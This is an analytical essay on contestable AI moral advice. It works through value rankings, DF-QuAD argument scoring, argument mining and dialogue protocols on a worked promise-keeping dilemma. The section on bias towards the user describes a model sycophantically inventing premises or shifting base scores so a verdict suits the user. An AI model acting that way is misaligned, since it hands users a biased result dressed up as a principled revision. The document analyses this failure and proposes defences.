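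This test discourages users from choosing a convenient ranking, but only if they care about the outcome of more than one case. Someone who asks only about Maya can still choose whichever ranking suits them, and someone with consistently terrible priorities passes. The test could also be unfair to people who are still making up their minds. Following the philosopher John Searle, Bench-Capon and colleagues argue that people usually work out their priorities during a debate rather than beforehand. A user who changes position after thinking about the journalist may be learning something. The system should allow the change if the user also accepts what it implies for the earlier case.

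Consistency may be a better test of the model than of the user. If no single ranking of values fits a model's verdicts on a hundred promises, a user could cite the conflicting verdicts as grounds for a challenge.

A developer or public body could also fix the ranking in advance. This would stop users from getting a verdict by declaring a preference, but it would also shut out sincere objections to the values, unless users could argue about the ranking and someone had to respond. Liao and colleagues think no single stakeholder should define morality for a system, because the rules would favour that stakeholder.

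A public body has a better claim than a developer to speak for everyone, but it has to derive one ranking from many. *Aggregation in Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks* (2019) studies this setting, where each person's ranking turns the same attacks into a different set of defeats. Majority voting may not produce a ranking at all. Suppose three equal groups hold these views:

- fidelity, then protection, then privacy
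- protection, then privacy, then fidelity
- privacy, then fidelity, then protection

If two-thirds of people rank fidelity above protection, two-thirds rank protection above privacy, and two-thirds rank privacy above fidelity, then whichever value the public body puts first, a majority would prefer another one.

Fixing only part of the ranking seems most defensible. Bench-Capon and colleagues allow an audience to leave some values unranked, and they call an argument objectively acceptable for that audience if it survives every way of completing the ranking. A public body could, for example, publish a rule that life ranks above property. The system would then give a firm verdict wherever all the permitted rankings agree and a conditional one elsewhere. Users could choose among the permitted rankings but not add others. Maya would probably still get a conditional answer after d, since a public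 body has little justification for ranking fidelity against protection for every family.

### Values that resist ranking

Perhaps some values can't be ranked at all. Fidelity and protection may be so different that neither matters more and they don't matter equally either. A ranking also ignores how much is at stake. If protection ranks above fidelity, saving the wife from a trivial loss outweighs keeping even the most solemn promise. Most people would rank the two values differently in different cases.

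Even a complete ranking of values may not settle a dispute when arguments promote several values at once. *Preference-based argumentation* (Kaci and van der Torre) extends Bench-Capon's framework to include such arguments. *Building Jiminy Cricket* (Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre, 2018), which describes an earlier version of Jiminy that did rank values, gives an example. A smart home detects a teenager smoking marijuana and has to decide whether to alert the police. The argument for alerting them promotes legality, which ranks first, and health, which ranks last. The argument against promotes health and the four values in between.

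Under one rule for comparing the two sides, a side passes if, for each value on the other side, it has a value that ranks at least as high. The police win under this rule because the other side has no value that ranks as high as legality. Under another rule, a side passes if all its values rank at least as high as some one value on the other side. Both sides pass because both include health, so they tie. Someone therefore has to choose the rule of comparison as well as the ranking.

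The best answer to these problems is to keep the method but not require a single ranking. If Maya's system leaves fidelity and protection unranked, both attacks succeed, and after d it again outputs {a, d} and {b, d}, which fairly describes two values that no one can compare. Where the stakes matter, a user of an extended framework can argue that b outweighs a in this case because the mortgage is large, without claiming that protection always comes first. Jiminy's priority rules also vary with the situation.

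Letting each case have its own preferences makes it harder to hold users to their earlier judgments. A user can then side with the journalist's source and with the brother's wife without contradiction. The system would need to ask how the two cases differ, much as a court does when a lawyer tries to avoid a precedent.

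## Giving arguments numerical strength and letting users change it

A ranking of values doesn't reflect how much is at stake, so it treats a ruinous mortgage and a trivial loan alike. Numbers can express the difference. A quantitative bipolar framework extends an argument graph by letting arguments support as well as attack each other, and by giving each one a base score between 0 and 1, which is its strength before its attackers and supporters are counted. A rule called a gradual semantics then computes a final strength for every argument.

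### The DF-QuAD rule

*Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2025) describes ArgLLMs, a system in which a language model writes arguments for and against a claim and scores them. A rule called DF-QuAD (discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate) then combines these scores to calculate the claim's overall strength.

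An argument with no attackers or supporters keeps its base score. For any other argument, the rule first combines the strengths *v*₁, …, *v*ₙ of its attackers into one number:

*F*(*v*₁, …, *v*ₙ) = 1 − (1 − *v*₁) × … × (1 − *v*ₙ)

Two attackers of strength 0.5 combine to 0.75, so several weak arguments can add up to a strong one. If there are no attackers, *F* is 0. The rule combines the supporters in the same way. Write *t* for the argument's base score, *A* for its combined attackers and *S* for its combined supporters. Its final strength is then:

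- *t*, if *A* = *S*
- *t* − *t* × (*A* − *S*), if *A* > *S*
- *t* + (1 − *t*) × (*S* − *A*), if *S* > *A*

If an argument's attackers outweigh its supporters, its strength falls below its base score by a share of that score. If the supporters outweigh the attackers, its strength rises above the base score by a share of the gap between that score and 1.

Freedman and colleagues apply the rule to trees, in which the disputed claim is the root and every other argument has exactly one path to it. Maya's earlier graph is not a tree, because a and b attack each other. It becomes one if the verdict "keep the secret" is the root, the promise supports the verdict, and b, the wife's interest in knowing about the debt, attacks the verdict. As before, c attacks b and d attacks c.

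Suppose the root has a neutral base score of 0.5, the promise 0.6, b 0.7, c 0.8 and d 0.9. The verdict stands if the root's final score is above 0.5, the threshold Freedman and colleagues use for calling a claim true. They chose this threshold because it suited claim checking and made the results easy to test, but they did not validate or tune it.

| | Before d | After d |
|---|---|---|
| c, the brother will tell her | 0.8 | 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.08 |
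| b, the debt | 0.7 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.14 | 0.7 − 0.7 × 0.08 = 0.644 |
| The promise | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Root, "keep the secret" | 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.14) = 0.73 | 0.5 − 0.5 × (0.644 − 0.6) = 0.478 |

Reply d therefore overturns the verdict, and anyone can check the arithmetic. Dung's grounded semantics gave no verdict here because it could not compare the promise with the debt.

### How fragile the answer is

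The new verdict depends on a small difference in b's base score. If that score had been 0.65 instead of 0.7, b's strength after accounting for d would have been 0.598, the root would have ended at 0.501, and "keep the secret" would have survived. Nobody can defend choosing 0.7 over 0.65 as a measure of how much it matters that the wife is about to take on a debt unknowingly.

Some of the results don't depend on that choice. Before d is added, argument c removes 80% of b's strength, so the verdict stands as long as the promise's base score is more than a fifth of b's. After d is added, c removes only 8%, so the promise needs more than 92% of b's score. The brother's refusal turns an easy case into one where the promise must count for nearly as much as the debt. A system should report that comparison, because a final strength of 0.478 looks far more precise than it is.

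The root's base score also affects the verdict. Freedman and colleagues tried setting it to the model's own confidence in the claim, which was usually more accurate on factual questions than starting from 0.5. In Maya's case, if the model started at 0.6 in favour of silence, the score would be 0.574 after d and the verdict would not change. The model's initial leaning would decide the outcome without appearing as an argument that the user could answer.

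Reply e can do more harm here than under Dung's rules, where a remark with no links changed nothing. If the system treats e as an attack on the root and gives it a base score of only 0.1, the root drops from 0.73 to 0.687 before d is counted, which isn't enough to change the verdict. But in the version where b scores 0.65 and the root ends at 0.501 after d, adding e lowers the root to 0.481 and reverses the moral verdict, even though e only reports that some friends disagree.

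The choice of semantics can have the same effect. Two common alternatives to DF-QuAD add up the supporters' strengths and subtract the attackers', giving a total *E*. Where *E* is positive, the quadratic energy rule closes a share *E*² / (1 + *E*²) of the gap between the base score and 1. Where *E* is negative, it removes the same share of the base score. The Euler-based rule sets the final strength to 1 − (1 − *t*²) / (1 + *t* × e^*E*), where e is the mathematical constant. With Maya's original base scores, the root's strengths are:

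| Semantics | Before d | After d |
|---|---|---|
| DF-QuAD | 0.730 | 0.478 |
| Quadratic energy | 0.515 | 0.5001 |
| Euler-based | 0.498 | 0.497 |

Only DF-QuAD changes the verdict on receiving d. Quadratic energy keeps it, barely, and the Euler-based rule rejects "keep the secret" from the start.

Disagreements like this are fairly common. *From User Preferences to Base Score Extraction Functions in Gradual Argumentation* (Civit, Rago and colleagues, 2026) compared the three rules on 30,000 random variants of a decision about whether a robot should feed a patient slowly or quickly. Quadratic energy and the Euler-based rule chose the same option in at least 96% of them, but DF-QuAD agreed with each of the other two in only 81 to 85%. It diverged most when base scores were close to 0 or 1, because under DF-QuAD a single attacker with a strength near 1 reduces its target's strength almost to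 0. That seems right for d, which flatly contradicts c, but it also means that a mistaken score of 0.95 can seriously distort the result.

### What the contestability properties guarantee

Freedman and colleagues prove two properties of how DF-QuAD responds when a user changes the graph. They call an argument "pro" if the path from it to the root contains an even number of attacks, and "con" if the number is odd. The promise has no attacks on its path and c has two, so both are pro. Argument b has one and d has three, so both are con.

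The first property, base score contestability, means that raising the base score of a pro argument never lowers the root's strength, and raising that of a con argument never raises it. The second, argument relation contestability, means that adding a pro argument never lowers the root's strength, and adding a con argument never raises it. A user who enters d can be sure that it won't strengthen the case for silence. Users of an ordinary chatbot have no such assurance, because nobody can prove how it will react to a new message.

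Both properties hold only if the graph is a tree and everything else in it stays the same. Suppose the user adds that the brother is too ashamed to speak. This could support the promise, because exposure would hurt him more, and also attack c, because it makes him less likely to tell his wife. The new argument would then have two paths to the root, one pro and one con, so the properties wouldn't apply.

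The guarantee covers only the direction of the effect. A change may be too small to alter the verdict, or may have no effect at all. If d had a base score of 1, c's strength would fall to 0, and further evidence against c would make no difference. Freedman and colleagues note that the quadratic energy rule satisfies stricter versions of both properties, in which the root's strength must change.

A stricter guarantee is not obviously better for moral verdicts, because it applies to e as well as d. Once e is in the graph as an attack, the same theorem ensures that e can't strengthen the verdict it attacks, and the strict version ensures that e weakens it. In Freedman and colleagues' example, a user spots a fallacy in an argument against a claim and cuts the argument's base score from 0.9 to 0.5, which changes the system's answer from false to true, the correct answer. The calculation would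 have been the same if the user had cut the score out of annoyance. These properties make a challenge effective whether or not it is justified, so its justification has to be checked separately.

### Working back from the verdict someone wants

Yin, Potyka and colleagues (2025), in *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation*, define the "contestability problem" as finding link weights that give a chosen argument a desired final strength. Every link has a weight between 0 and 1, and they multiply an attacker's or supporter's strength by that weight before combining it with the others. The weight represents how relevant the attacker or supporter is to the argument it targets, while an argument's base score represents how believable it is in advance. In their example, a system rates a film at 0.827, and a user who thinks it deserves 0.3 wants the weights adjusted to match.

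The first step is to work out which strengths are attainable. An argument is strongest when every support link in the graph has weight 1 and every attack link has weight 0. It is weakest when its own attack links have weight 1, its own support links have weight 0, and its attackers are as strong as possible. Every strength in between is attainable because strength varies continuously with the weights. In Maya's graph, the root's strength can be anywhere from 0.15 to 0.8, so someone allowed to set the weights freely can reach either verdict without adding an argument.

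To find suitable weights, Yin and colleagues measure how sensitive the chosen argument is to each link, meaning how fast its strength changes as the link's weight increases slightly. In mathematical terms this is a gradient. After d, with all weights at 1, the figures for Maya's root are:

- promise to root: +0.300
- b to root: −0.322
- c to b: +0.028
- d to c: −0.252

The algorithm changes each weight in proportion to its gradient, keeps it between 0 and 1, recalculates, and repeats until the strength is close enough to the target. Suppose someone wants the recommendation to return to "keep the secret". The two links with positive gradients already have the maximum weight, so the algorithm reduces the weights of the other two. With a step size of 0.7, one round lowers the weight of b's link to 0.77 and d's to 0.82, which raises the root's strength from 0.478 to 0.585.

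Yin and colleagues tested the method on randomly generated graphs. Some had 10 to 100 arguments and resembled recommender systems, and others resembled small neural networks with up to 904 links. For each graph, the target was halfway between the lowest and highest attainable strengths. The algorithm reached every target, although it occasionally had to restart from different weights. It took under 1.5 seconds on average for the graphs resembling recommender systems and at most 12.5 seconds for those resembling neural networks. No users took part, so the experiments don't show whether people can understand the suggested changes or would endorse them.

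Working backwards from a desired answer is harmless for films, because users are the authority on their own taste. But one of the two changes that rescued Maya's verdict was to treat the brother's refusal as less relevant to whether he will tell his wife. The only support for that change is that it helps produce the desired answer, which makes it rationalisation. Working backwards also fails to meet the definition of contestation, which requires grounds, because the contestability problem takes a desired strength as its input and doesn't require a reason for it.

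The search is still useful if the system shows its result to the user without applying it, because the result identifies what the user would have to argue for. *Strength Change Explanations in Quantitative Argumentation* (Kampik, Yin and colleagues, 2026) offers a version that suits this purpose better. It changes base scores instead of link weights, lets the designer specify which arguments may change, and looks for solutions where the total change is small. Maya's system could keep the scores of c and d fixed, since they concern facts, and allow changes only to the promise and b. The smallest change that restores "keep the secret" is then to raise the promise from 0.6 to just over 0.644. A user who wants that verdict then knows they have to argue that this promise matters slightly more than the system assumed. If there is no solution under such restrictions, the user learns that they can't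 reach the verdict they want without disputing a fact or adding an argument.

Someone who starts out certain that Maya should tell may reasonably conclude that they had been overrating promises. But then promises should also count for less in other situations. The system that Dejl and colleagues built for medical decisions makes the effect on other cases easy to check. It stores each argument with the conditions under which it applies, and a new base score affects every case that meets them. A user who wants the promise to count for less could see which other verdicts would change. If the user rejects all of those changes and can't say how Maya's case is different, the adjustment was probably a rationalisation.

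### Language models as judges of a debate

A developer could instead ask a language model to weigh the arguments directly, without the arithmetic. *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues, 2025) tested how closely models' judgments match those of a gradual semantics. The test used 19 debates from the website DebatePedia, averaging 13 arguments each, and the three acts of the jury play *Twelve Angry Men*, with 39, 33 and 11 arguments. Four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet, were given each debate as a numbered list of statements and ranked the statements by strength. The list didn't show which statements attacked or supported others. Sanayei and colleagues compared these rankings with those that QuAD, the predecessor of DF-QuAD, computed from the full graph.

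The table gives the average rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

| Instructions to the model | DebatePedia | *Twelve Angry Men* |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Step-by-step reasoning, no examples | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| Step-by-step reasoning, three worked examples | 0.46 | 0.35 |

The models did worse on long debates. With the worked examples, the correlation was 0.43 for the shortest act of the play but 0.33 and 0.28 for the two longer ones. Argument length also mattered. On DebatePedia, plain requests gave a correlation of 0.42 for the shortest quarter of arguments and 0.11 for the second-longest quarter, though worked examples removed almost all of this difference.

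Changing the order of the statements had a more troubling effect. When Sanayei and colleagues rearranged them without changing the underlying graph, Llama 3 70B's correlation with worked examples fell from 0.45 to 0.34 on DebatePedia and from 0.35 to 0.17 on the play. The model had apparently relied on the natural flow of conversation to work out which statement answered which. In DF-QuAD, by contrast, d has the same effect whether the user mentions it first or last, so users can't gain or lose by the order in which they raise their points.

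QuAD gave every argument a base score of 0.5, so its ranking reflected only the pattern of attacks and supports. A model would have lost points for sensibly marking down a silly argument that nobody had answered, so these results don't show that the models judged the debates badly. The models also date from 2024 and early 2025, and since larger ones did better within the Llama family, current models may well come closer to QuAD's ranking. But even a perfect match would only reproduce what a short program computes exactly. It makes more sense to leave the calculation to the program and use the model, if at all, for what the program can't do, such as proposing the base scores.

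### What the numbers mean and where they should come from

*Change in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation* (2025) describes an argument's final strength as its credence or its importance. For moral arguments, these are very different. The 0.9 for d is a credence, representing how likely it is that the brother has refused. Nobody doubts that Maya promised, so the promise's 0.6 must represent how much the promise matters. Argument b involves both, since its force depends on how likely the wife is to refuse the loan and how bad it would be for her to sign without knowing.

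DF-QuAD treats all these numbers alike. This does little harm in the lower part of Maya's tree. If there is an 80% chance that the brother will tell his wife, it is reasonable to discount the worry about her ignorance by 80%. At the root, though, the rule compares the importance of a promise with the discounted importance of a debt, which is meaningful only if both are on the same scale. A developer can check credences against outcomes, because about nine in ten claims that score 0.9 should turn out to be true, but there is no such check for importance.

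Researchers have not settled where base scores should come from, even outside ethics. *Intrinsic Argument Strength in Structured Argumentation* (2021) notes that no standard method exists for deriving them from an argument's premises and rules, and *Have You Been Convinced?* (2026) still calls the choice of initial strengths in real debates underexplored. Freedman and colleagues have the language model supply the scores, and concede that people would probably disagree widely about an argument's right score. Without a settled method, a sycophantic model in a dispute over a moral verdict can also please the user by scoring b at 0.7 instead of 0.65, while leaving every argument and link intact.

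Civit and colleagues list other sources, including experts and votes. Votes would be a poor choice here because they would make e a legitimate input, and the user's friends could raise b's score just by agreeing with it. Their own method starts from one person's preferences. The user ranks the arguments, and a formula spaces their scores between an upper and a lower limit, leaving wider gaps where the user much prefers one argument to the next. If the order is d, c, b, promise and the limits are 0.9 and 0.6, the formula produces exactly the scores in Maya's example. But if the limits are 0.9 and 0.1, the same order gives the promise so little weight that the root is at 0.483 even before d. The brother's refusal then no longer affects the verdict, although the user's preferences have not changed. Letting the user supply the order also brings back the problem with rankings of values, since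 anyone can put the convenient argument first.

The most defensible approach is to treat the two kinds of number separately. Credences should come from evidence, including how reliable the source is, and a user should be able to change them by supplying more evidence. The developer or a public body could publish a range of importance for each kind of consideration before a dispute begins, and the system could give a firm verdict only when every value in the ranges gives the same answer. Suppose the promise may score from 0.55 to 0.65 and b from 0.65 to 0.75. Before d, the root lies between 0.70 and 0.76, so "keep the secret" is firm. After d, it lies between 0.43 and 0.526, and the system should tell the user that the answer now depends on how much this promise matters compared with this debt. A user could still argue that a range is wrong, or that the case falls outside it because the mortgage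 is unusually large, but would have to give a reason that applies to other promises and other debts.

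## Turning a user's objection into a formal argument

Value rankings and base scores apply only to arguments already in the graph, but users write their objections in ordinary, often angry, sentences. Argument mining automatically extracts arguments and the links between them from text. In Maya's case, it determines whether d enters the graph as an attack on c and whether e enters as an attack on anything.

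### From a message to a graph

Suppose the user replies: "Are you stupid? I know a promise is a promise, but he has now said he will not tell her. I feel you are wrong and my friends agree. He isn't going to say a word." The message contains d and e, along with an insult, a concession and a repetition. A good extractor would produce the following:

| Step | Output |
|---|---|
| Find the claims and premises | "A promise is a promise"; "he has now said he will not tell her"; "you are wrong"; "my friends agree"; "he isn't going to say a word". The insult drops out. |
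| Restore unstated premises | For the refusal: someone who says he will keep quiet probably will. For the friends' agreement: nothing that the message supports. |
| Link to existing arguments | The refusal attacks c. "You are wrong" opposes the verdict but gives no reason to link. |
| Detect repetition | "A promise is a promise" repeats a. "He isn't going to say a word" repeats the refusal. |

The graph gains one argument, d, and one attack. The system should also record e as an unexplained disagreement, so the user can see that it processed the whole message.

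*An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining* (Pirozelli, Rocha and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that follows a similar sequence, with a separate prompt for each step. It finds the claims and premises, merges those that make the same point, and rewrites them so that each makes sense alone, for example by replacing "he" with "Maya's brother". It then identifies the main conclusion, looks for statements that support or attack it, and repeats the search for each statement it links. Later prompts add unstated premises and identify undercutting attacks.

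In one of their examples, a teacher will have to pass every student because the college's board doesn't want to lose tuition fees. The conclusion follows only if the teacher has to do what the board wants, so the system added that premise. Reply d leaves out even more, with no mention of c or of what Maya should do. The system couldn't handle arguments with an unstated conclusion, but this is less of a problem in a dispute, where the existing graph supplies a list of possible targets.

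A more serious problem for moral dilemmas is that the system's standard output is a graph without cycles. Arguments a and b attack each other, so such a graph could include only one of these attacks. Once d is added, grounded semantics would return "keep the secret" if the graph included a's attack on b and "tell" if it included b's attack on a, even though the full graph supports neither verdict.

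### Schemes and critical questions

An argumentation scheme is a common pattern of reasoning with its premises and conclusion laid out. Douglas Walton, Chris Reed and Fabrizio Macagno compiled the best-known catalogue. Each scheme has its own critical questions. *Benchmarking Critical Questions Generation* (Calvo Figueras and Agerri, 2025) gives the example of someone who says you don't need sunscreen today because Dr Smith says it isn't necessary in May. This is an argument from expert opinion, so you can ask whether Dr Smith is an expert in skin care, whether other experts agree, and what exactly Dr Smith said. The argument creates a presumption in favour of its conclusion, but that presumption lapses if such a question has no good answer.

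Henselmans and colleagues used critical questions to test models' own reasoning, but they can also help a system work out what a user's objection is aimed at. *Computational Representation of Practical Argument*, by Atkinson, Bench-Capon and McBurney, applies the idea to arguments about what to do. Katie Atkinson and Trevor Bench-Capon's scheme for practical reasoning has five parts, which fit the advice to keep the secret as follows:

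- In the current circumstances (Maya has promised silence, and her brother will tell his wife before she signs),
- Maya should perform this action (keep the secret),
- which will bring about new circumstances (the wife hears the news from her husband, and Maya has kept her word),
- which realise a goal (the promise is kept without harm to the wife),
- and promote a value (fidelity).

Reply d concerns whether the circumstances are as described. They are not, so we must also ask whether the action will still have the stated result. If the brother stays silent, Maya's silence will leave his wife uninformed.

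An objection about values raises a different critical question, "Does action A demote some other value?", which is one of sixteen that *Towards Dialogues for Joint Human-AI Reasoning and Value Alignment* (2024) counts for the scheme. If a user objects that silence would expose the wife to a ruinous debt, the graph already contains that answer as b. If the user says that silence would make Maya a party to a lie, the answer introduces honesty, a value that is not yet in the graph, so the system should add an argument. An objection such as "Promises matter less than debts" still belongs in the ranking.

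The scheme suits b better than a. Argument b supports telling the wife because of what this would achieve, whereas argument a is that Maya is bound by her word. Treating a kept promise as a goal makes it one more outcome to weigh against others, which someone who takes promises seriously might reject. The 2024 paper proposes variants of the scheme for arguments about rights, including one that forbids actions that violate an established right. It also calls for more schemes designed for ethics, and a scheme for promises would be an obvious addition.

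Argumentation schemes alone don't exclude e. It fits argument from popular opinion, one of the schemes in Walton's catalogue, fairly well: "My friends think you are wrong, so you probably are." *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) points out that the same schemes can reconstruct fallacies, which persuade because they resemble legitimate reasoning. The critical questions are more useful here because the system can use them to ask for the friends' reasons. It should leave e unlinked until the user answers.

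### How accurately models do this

Researchers usually report an F1 score, which combines the share of a model's findings that are correct with the share of correct items it finds, with 1 as a perfect score. On 42 short textbook arguments, the system from Pirozelli and colleagues scored 0.76 at finding claims and premises and identified the main conclusion 92.5% of the time. On student essays, where each extract had to match the annotators' exactly, its F1 fell to 0.33, compared with 0.85 for a specially trained system from 2022. A chatbot doesn't need exact boundaries, so the textbook result is more relevant, although textbook arguments are much tidier than the message from Maya's user.

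Linking the statements is harder. Baba and Chudziak (2026), in *From Argument Components to Graphs*, gave Gemini 2.5 models pairs of statements from 80 student essays and asked whether the first supported the second, attacked it, or did neither. Their best method scored 0.63 for support and 0.43 for attack, while older language models trained on such essays scored only 0.07 and 0.17 for attack. Only 42 of the 2,407 pairs were attacks, so a few different answers would noticeably change the attack score. Students also mostly support their own thesis, whereas disputes center on attacks, so the models could perform better or worse on disputes.

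*A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (Pietroń, Tomski and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could tell if a sentence argued for a position, against it, or not at all. GPT-5.2 was right 78.0% of the time on sentences about eight controversial topics. Some of its mistakes were debatable. The human annotators agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.72, and nearly half of 442 disputed answers about abortion were borderline. Even so, the researchers judged about 80% of the 442 to be real errors.

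GPT-5.2 tended to read neutral sentences as arguments, which could let e into the graph. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b often treated factual statements as neutral even when they made a point, which could keep d out. Both models, and a version of DeepSeek, also sometimes mistook the concession for the main point in sentences containing "but" or "although", as when a writer declares support for gun rights but then calls for restrictions. If the system made the same mistake with Maya's user, it would record the user as defending the promise.

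Results on the remaining steps vary widely. *ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026) combines 33 datasets into 46 tasks. Spotting personal attacks was among the easier tasks, and GPT-4.1 reached an F1 of 0.87, so insults should cause little trouble. Judging how similar two arguments are, which a system needs to do to detect repetition, was much harder. GPT-4.1 scored 0.44 at sorting pairs into four categories. Three open-weight models scored 0.13 to 0.27 at sorting arguments into seven schemes, but Vasileiou and colleagues cite work in which larger models classified complex schemes well after seeing a few examples.

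The best model Ajjour and colleagues tested scored 0.91 at choosing which of two candidates for an unstated premise connected a reason to its claim. A system that handles a real objection has to write the premise itself. People rated the premises that Pirozelli's system added 2.86 out of 3 on average, but they were judging whether the premises completed the argument, and a premise can do that without being what the speaker meant.

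Generating critical questions is also difficult. Calvo Figueras and Agerri collected 220 texts from debates and online discussions, with about 5,000 questions that annotators labelled useful, unhelpful or invalid. The annotators agreed moderately (kappa 0.54). Of eleven models from 2024 and 2025, the best produced useful questions about 57% of the time. The system in *ELLIS Alicante at CQs-Gen 2025* (Favero, Frases and colleagues, 2025) won a competition on the same data with a score of 67.6 out of 100. One model writes eight questions, using the relevant schemes for half of them, and another picks the best three.

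The second model added little. In a development test, 59% of its picks were useful, compared with 56% of random picks, while a perfect selector would have reached 94%. Calvo Figueras and Agerri found a similar weakness. When models labelled questions as useful or not without reference examples, their agreement with people was no higher than 0.1. Models can often write a good question but fail to recognise it. A system can avoid this problem by using the standard questions for an argument scheme, such as popular opinion, but only if it identifies the scheme correctly.

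Current models probably do better, since the newest model in these tests is GPT-5.2. Each step also depends on the ones before it, and Vasileiou and colleagues cite evidence that models do well on individual tasks but worse when the tasks form a chain. If each of four steps were right 90% of the time and the errors were independent, the whole sequence would be right 66% of the time.

### What extraction errors do to the verdict

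Suppose the extractor records d but misses its attack on c. The grounded extension becomes {a, c, d}, and the verdict remains "keep the secret". The system now accepts both that the brother has said he won't tell his wife and that he will tell her. A consistency check might not flag this, because people sometimes do what they have said they won't. The user sees d on the list of accepted arguments and may conclude that it was considered and outweighed, when the system never compared it with anything. Openly rejecting d would do less harm, because the user would know what to dispute.

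An invented premise has the opposite effect. Suppose the user sends only e, and the extractor helpfully adds that the friends know the family and have heard the whole story. It records e as an attack on the verdict with a base score of 0.6. Under DF-QuAD, with the base scores used earlier, b has a strength of 0.14 before d, so the two attackers combine to

1 − (1 − 0.14) × (1 − 0.6) = 0.656

This is more than the promise's 0.6, so the verdict's strength falls from 0.73 to 0.472 and "keep the secret" loses, even though the brother has not refused anything. Any score for e above about 0.535 would have been enough to defeat it.

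A system that fails to detect repetition can do the same damage more slowly. If e has a score of 0.1, recording it once leaves the verdict standing, but if the system treats each repetition as a new argument, the eighth copy lowers the verdict's strength to 0.485. Extra copies make no difference under Dung's rules, so a system that uses numbers needs to be much better at detecting repetition. But a system that merges arguments too readily can lose new facts, for example if the user adds that the brother has hidden the bank's letters and the system files this as another version of d.

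### Bias towards the user

A model that extracts or scores arguments can be sycophantic too. If its input includes the whole conversation, that input can show who is objecting and which verdict that person wants. The model might then link e to a, credit the friends with knowledge the user never mentioned, or adjust b's score to suit the user. The program would then calculate correctly from a biased graph, and the result would look like a principled revision. The risk is realistic, since the models Kim and Flanigan tested often used a bare report of majority opinion in their moral reasoning.

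The extraction scores above don't measure this risk, because they come from essays, debates and textbook examples whose writers were not trying to change the model's answer. But they do suggest that models respond to more than an argument's content. When gpt-oss-120b mistook neutral sentences about the death penalty for arguments, it read two-thirds of them as opposing it. Pietroń and colleagues suspect that models assign the position they expect on a topic. When asked in ArgBench whether one argument was better or worse than another, Mistral-22B answered "better" 89% of the time. Neither result involves pleasing a user, but a model influenced by expectations and labels might also be influenced by a user's wishes.

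A developer could measure the effect by applying BASIL's comparison of speakers to the extractor and also varying which verdict the speaker wants. The links and scores should stay the same when the speaker or the desired verdict changes.

An obvious remedy is to hide the user's identity and preferred verdict from the extractor, which would see only the sentences and the existing arguments. Kim and Khashabi found that most models were harder to sway as judges than in conversation, which gives this some support. However, the extractor could still tell from d which verdict it supports, and the source is still relevant to judging whether d is true. One model could therefore link d without knowing the source, and a separate step could use the source to estimate how likely d is to be true.

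Using several models or prompts is less promising. Pietroń and colleagues raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 78.0% to 80.4% by asking four versions of the question and taking a vote, but voting can't remove a bias that all the versions share. Baba and Chudziak had two models argue over each link while a third judged. Across all pairs, this corrected 249 labels and made 236 correct ones wrong. It helped when the first model was unsure, but when that model was confident, most changes were for the worse. If the extractor is already confident that e attacks nothing, a debate mainly adds the risk that another model will produce a spurious reason why it does.

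The system could also ask the user to confirm what it has recorded. For the message above, it might reply: "I have recorded that he now refuses to tell her, which counts against my assumption that he would. I have not recorded a reason for your friends' view. What is it?" Vasileiou and colleagues propose linking every argument to the words it came from and letting people edit the graph. An invented premise would then stand out because it would have no words to link to.

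Confirmation should work well against missed attacks, since users have good reason to point out that the system has ignored their best argument. It is a much weaker defence against invented premises that help the user. The system should therefore not use such a premise until the user states it in their own words, without a prompt that suggests what to say. The user might still say something false, but it would then be the user's own claim, which the system can question.

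Vasileiou and colleagues leave open how easily people can find and correct mistakes in a graph, and whether checking a graph takes longer than working alone. Someone who wants advice about a family secret is unlikely to check every link. The system can reduce the work by recalculating the verdict with and without each uncertain entry, and asking the user only about entries that change it.

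## Rules for the exchange between user and model

A system can record d correctly and still fail the user if the model is free to ignore it and repeat the verdict. An argument graph determines which arguments stand, but not who has to answer whom or when someone has to give up a claim. Prakken's *Historical Overview of Formal Argumentation* distinguishes argumentation-based inference, which draws conclusions from a given body of information, from argumentation-based dialogue, which regulates a verbal exchange meant to resolve a conflict of opinion.

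A dialogue protocol specifies which moves each party may make at each point. Other rules specify how a move changes the parties' commitments, when the exchange ends and who has won. *Formal systems for persuasion dialogue* (Prakken, 2006) reviews protocols for what Walton and Krabbe call a persuasion dialogue, in which parties with conflicting points of view try to persuade each other by argument. A request for advice becomes a persuasion dialogue when the user disputes the answer. It should not become a negotiation, in which the parties settle a conflict of interest with a deal, because moving halfway towards the user's opinion does not in itself improve the model's answer.

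A protocol for disputed verdicts should establish whether the verdict still holds after the user's objections. Some protocols are designed to persuade the user instead. In *Strategic Argumentation Dialogues for Persuasion* (2021), the system opens with the argument the user is meant to accept, and at the end the researchers ask how far the user believes it.

### Moves and commitments

The systems that Prakken reviews share most of their moves:

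| Move | Usual replies | Effect on the speaker's commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Claim *p* | Ask why, claim the opposite, or concede *p* | Adds *p* |
| Ask why *p* | Give a reason for *p*, or withdraw *p* | None |
| Give a reason (*p* since *q*) | Ask why *q*, concede *q*, or, in some systems, give a counterargument | Adds *q* and, in some systems, *p* |
| Concede *p* | None | Adds *p* |
| Withdraw *p* | None | Removes *p* |

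Each party has a commitment store, a public record of the claims it has accepted and must defend or withdraw. The idea comes from the philosopher Charles Hamblin. A party's commitments need not match its beliefs. For example, an accused person can maintain their innocence throughout a trial while knowing they are guilty. This makes the idea convenient for language models, because people can hold a model to what it has said without working out what it believes. The record also shows whether the model said what a user attributes to it.

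Only some commitments carry a burden of proof, a duty to defend the claim when someone asks why. In *The Problem of Retraction in Critical Discussion*, Krabbe (1999) attaches this burden to assertions but not to mere concessions. If the model accepts the user's word that the brother has refused, it has only made a concession, so the user can't then demand that the model prove it.

Some systems commit people to claims they merely left unchallenged. In an early system by the logician Jim Mackenzie, a claim commits the listener as well as the speaker until the listener challenges it. *An Explanation-oriented Inquiry Dialogue Game for Expert Collaborative Recommendations* (2025) has a similar rule: once all the participants have agreed to end the dialogue, statements that nobody challenged count as agreed. That is reasonable for experts preparing a joint recommendation, but a user's silence should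 not count as agreement, because someone skimming a long chatbot reply will miss things.

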